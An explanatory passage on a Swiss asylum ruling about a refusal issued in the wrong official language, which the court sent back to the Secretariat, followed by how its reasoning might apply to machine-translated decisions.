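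Swiss law normally required the decision to be in the official language of the place where the applicant lived. The Secretariat relied on an exception for temporary staffing needs, saying it was trying to clear a backlog of older cases. Under a 2004 precedent, it could use another official language only if it protected his right to a fair procedure and an effective appeal. One way was to have someone translate the decision for him orally.

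After he appealed, the judge asked the Secretariat to respond and pointed out the language problem. The Secretariat replaced the decision with a new one, again in French with only the operative part, which states the outcome, in German. The operative part was almost identical, but the reasoning was completely different. This undermined the Secretariat's claim that the operative part summarised the essential points, since someone who read only German could not have learned from it how the reasoning had changed.

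The man's appeal also suggested that he had not understood the refusal. Much of it appeared to come from a standard text, and it barely addressed the Secretariat's reasons for disbelieving him. It also disputed statements about Kurdish areas that were not in the February decision. The translated outcome had enabled him to appeal on time, but not to respond to the reasons for the refusal. The court sent the case back to the Secretariat.

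The court confirmed, however, that when an applicant has professional representation during the appeal, a refusal will not normally be set aside only because it is in the wrong official language. The Secretariat may instead have to pay the reasonable costs of fixing the problem, such as a translation. This avoids repeating a decision that a lawyer can already read and challenge.

But a lawyer who reads French may need the applicant's help to answer the refusal. If it cites a contradiction about who was hiding in an orchard, only the applicant can explain what happened. The lawyer therefore has to discuss the reasons with the applicant before the appeal deadline, in a shared language or through an interpreter.

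The ruling concerned a choice between two Swiss official languages, not a general right to a decision in the applicant's native language, and it did not involve machine translation. If the court's reasoning were applied to machine translation, the test would be whether the applicant understood the reasons well enough to answer them. A good machine translation of the whole French decision into German might have helped this man more than a perfect human translation of the outcome alone. The authority would have more reason to ask a Tigrinya speaker to check a refusal translated into Tigrinya before sending it, because an error in the reasons could lead the applicant to answer an accusation that the authority never made.
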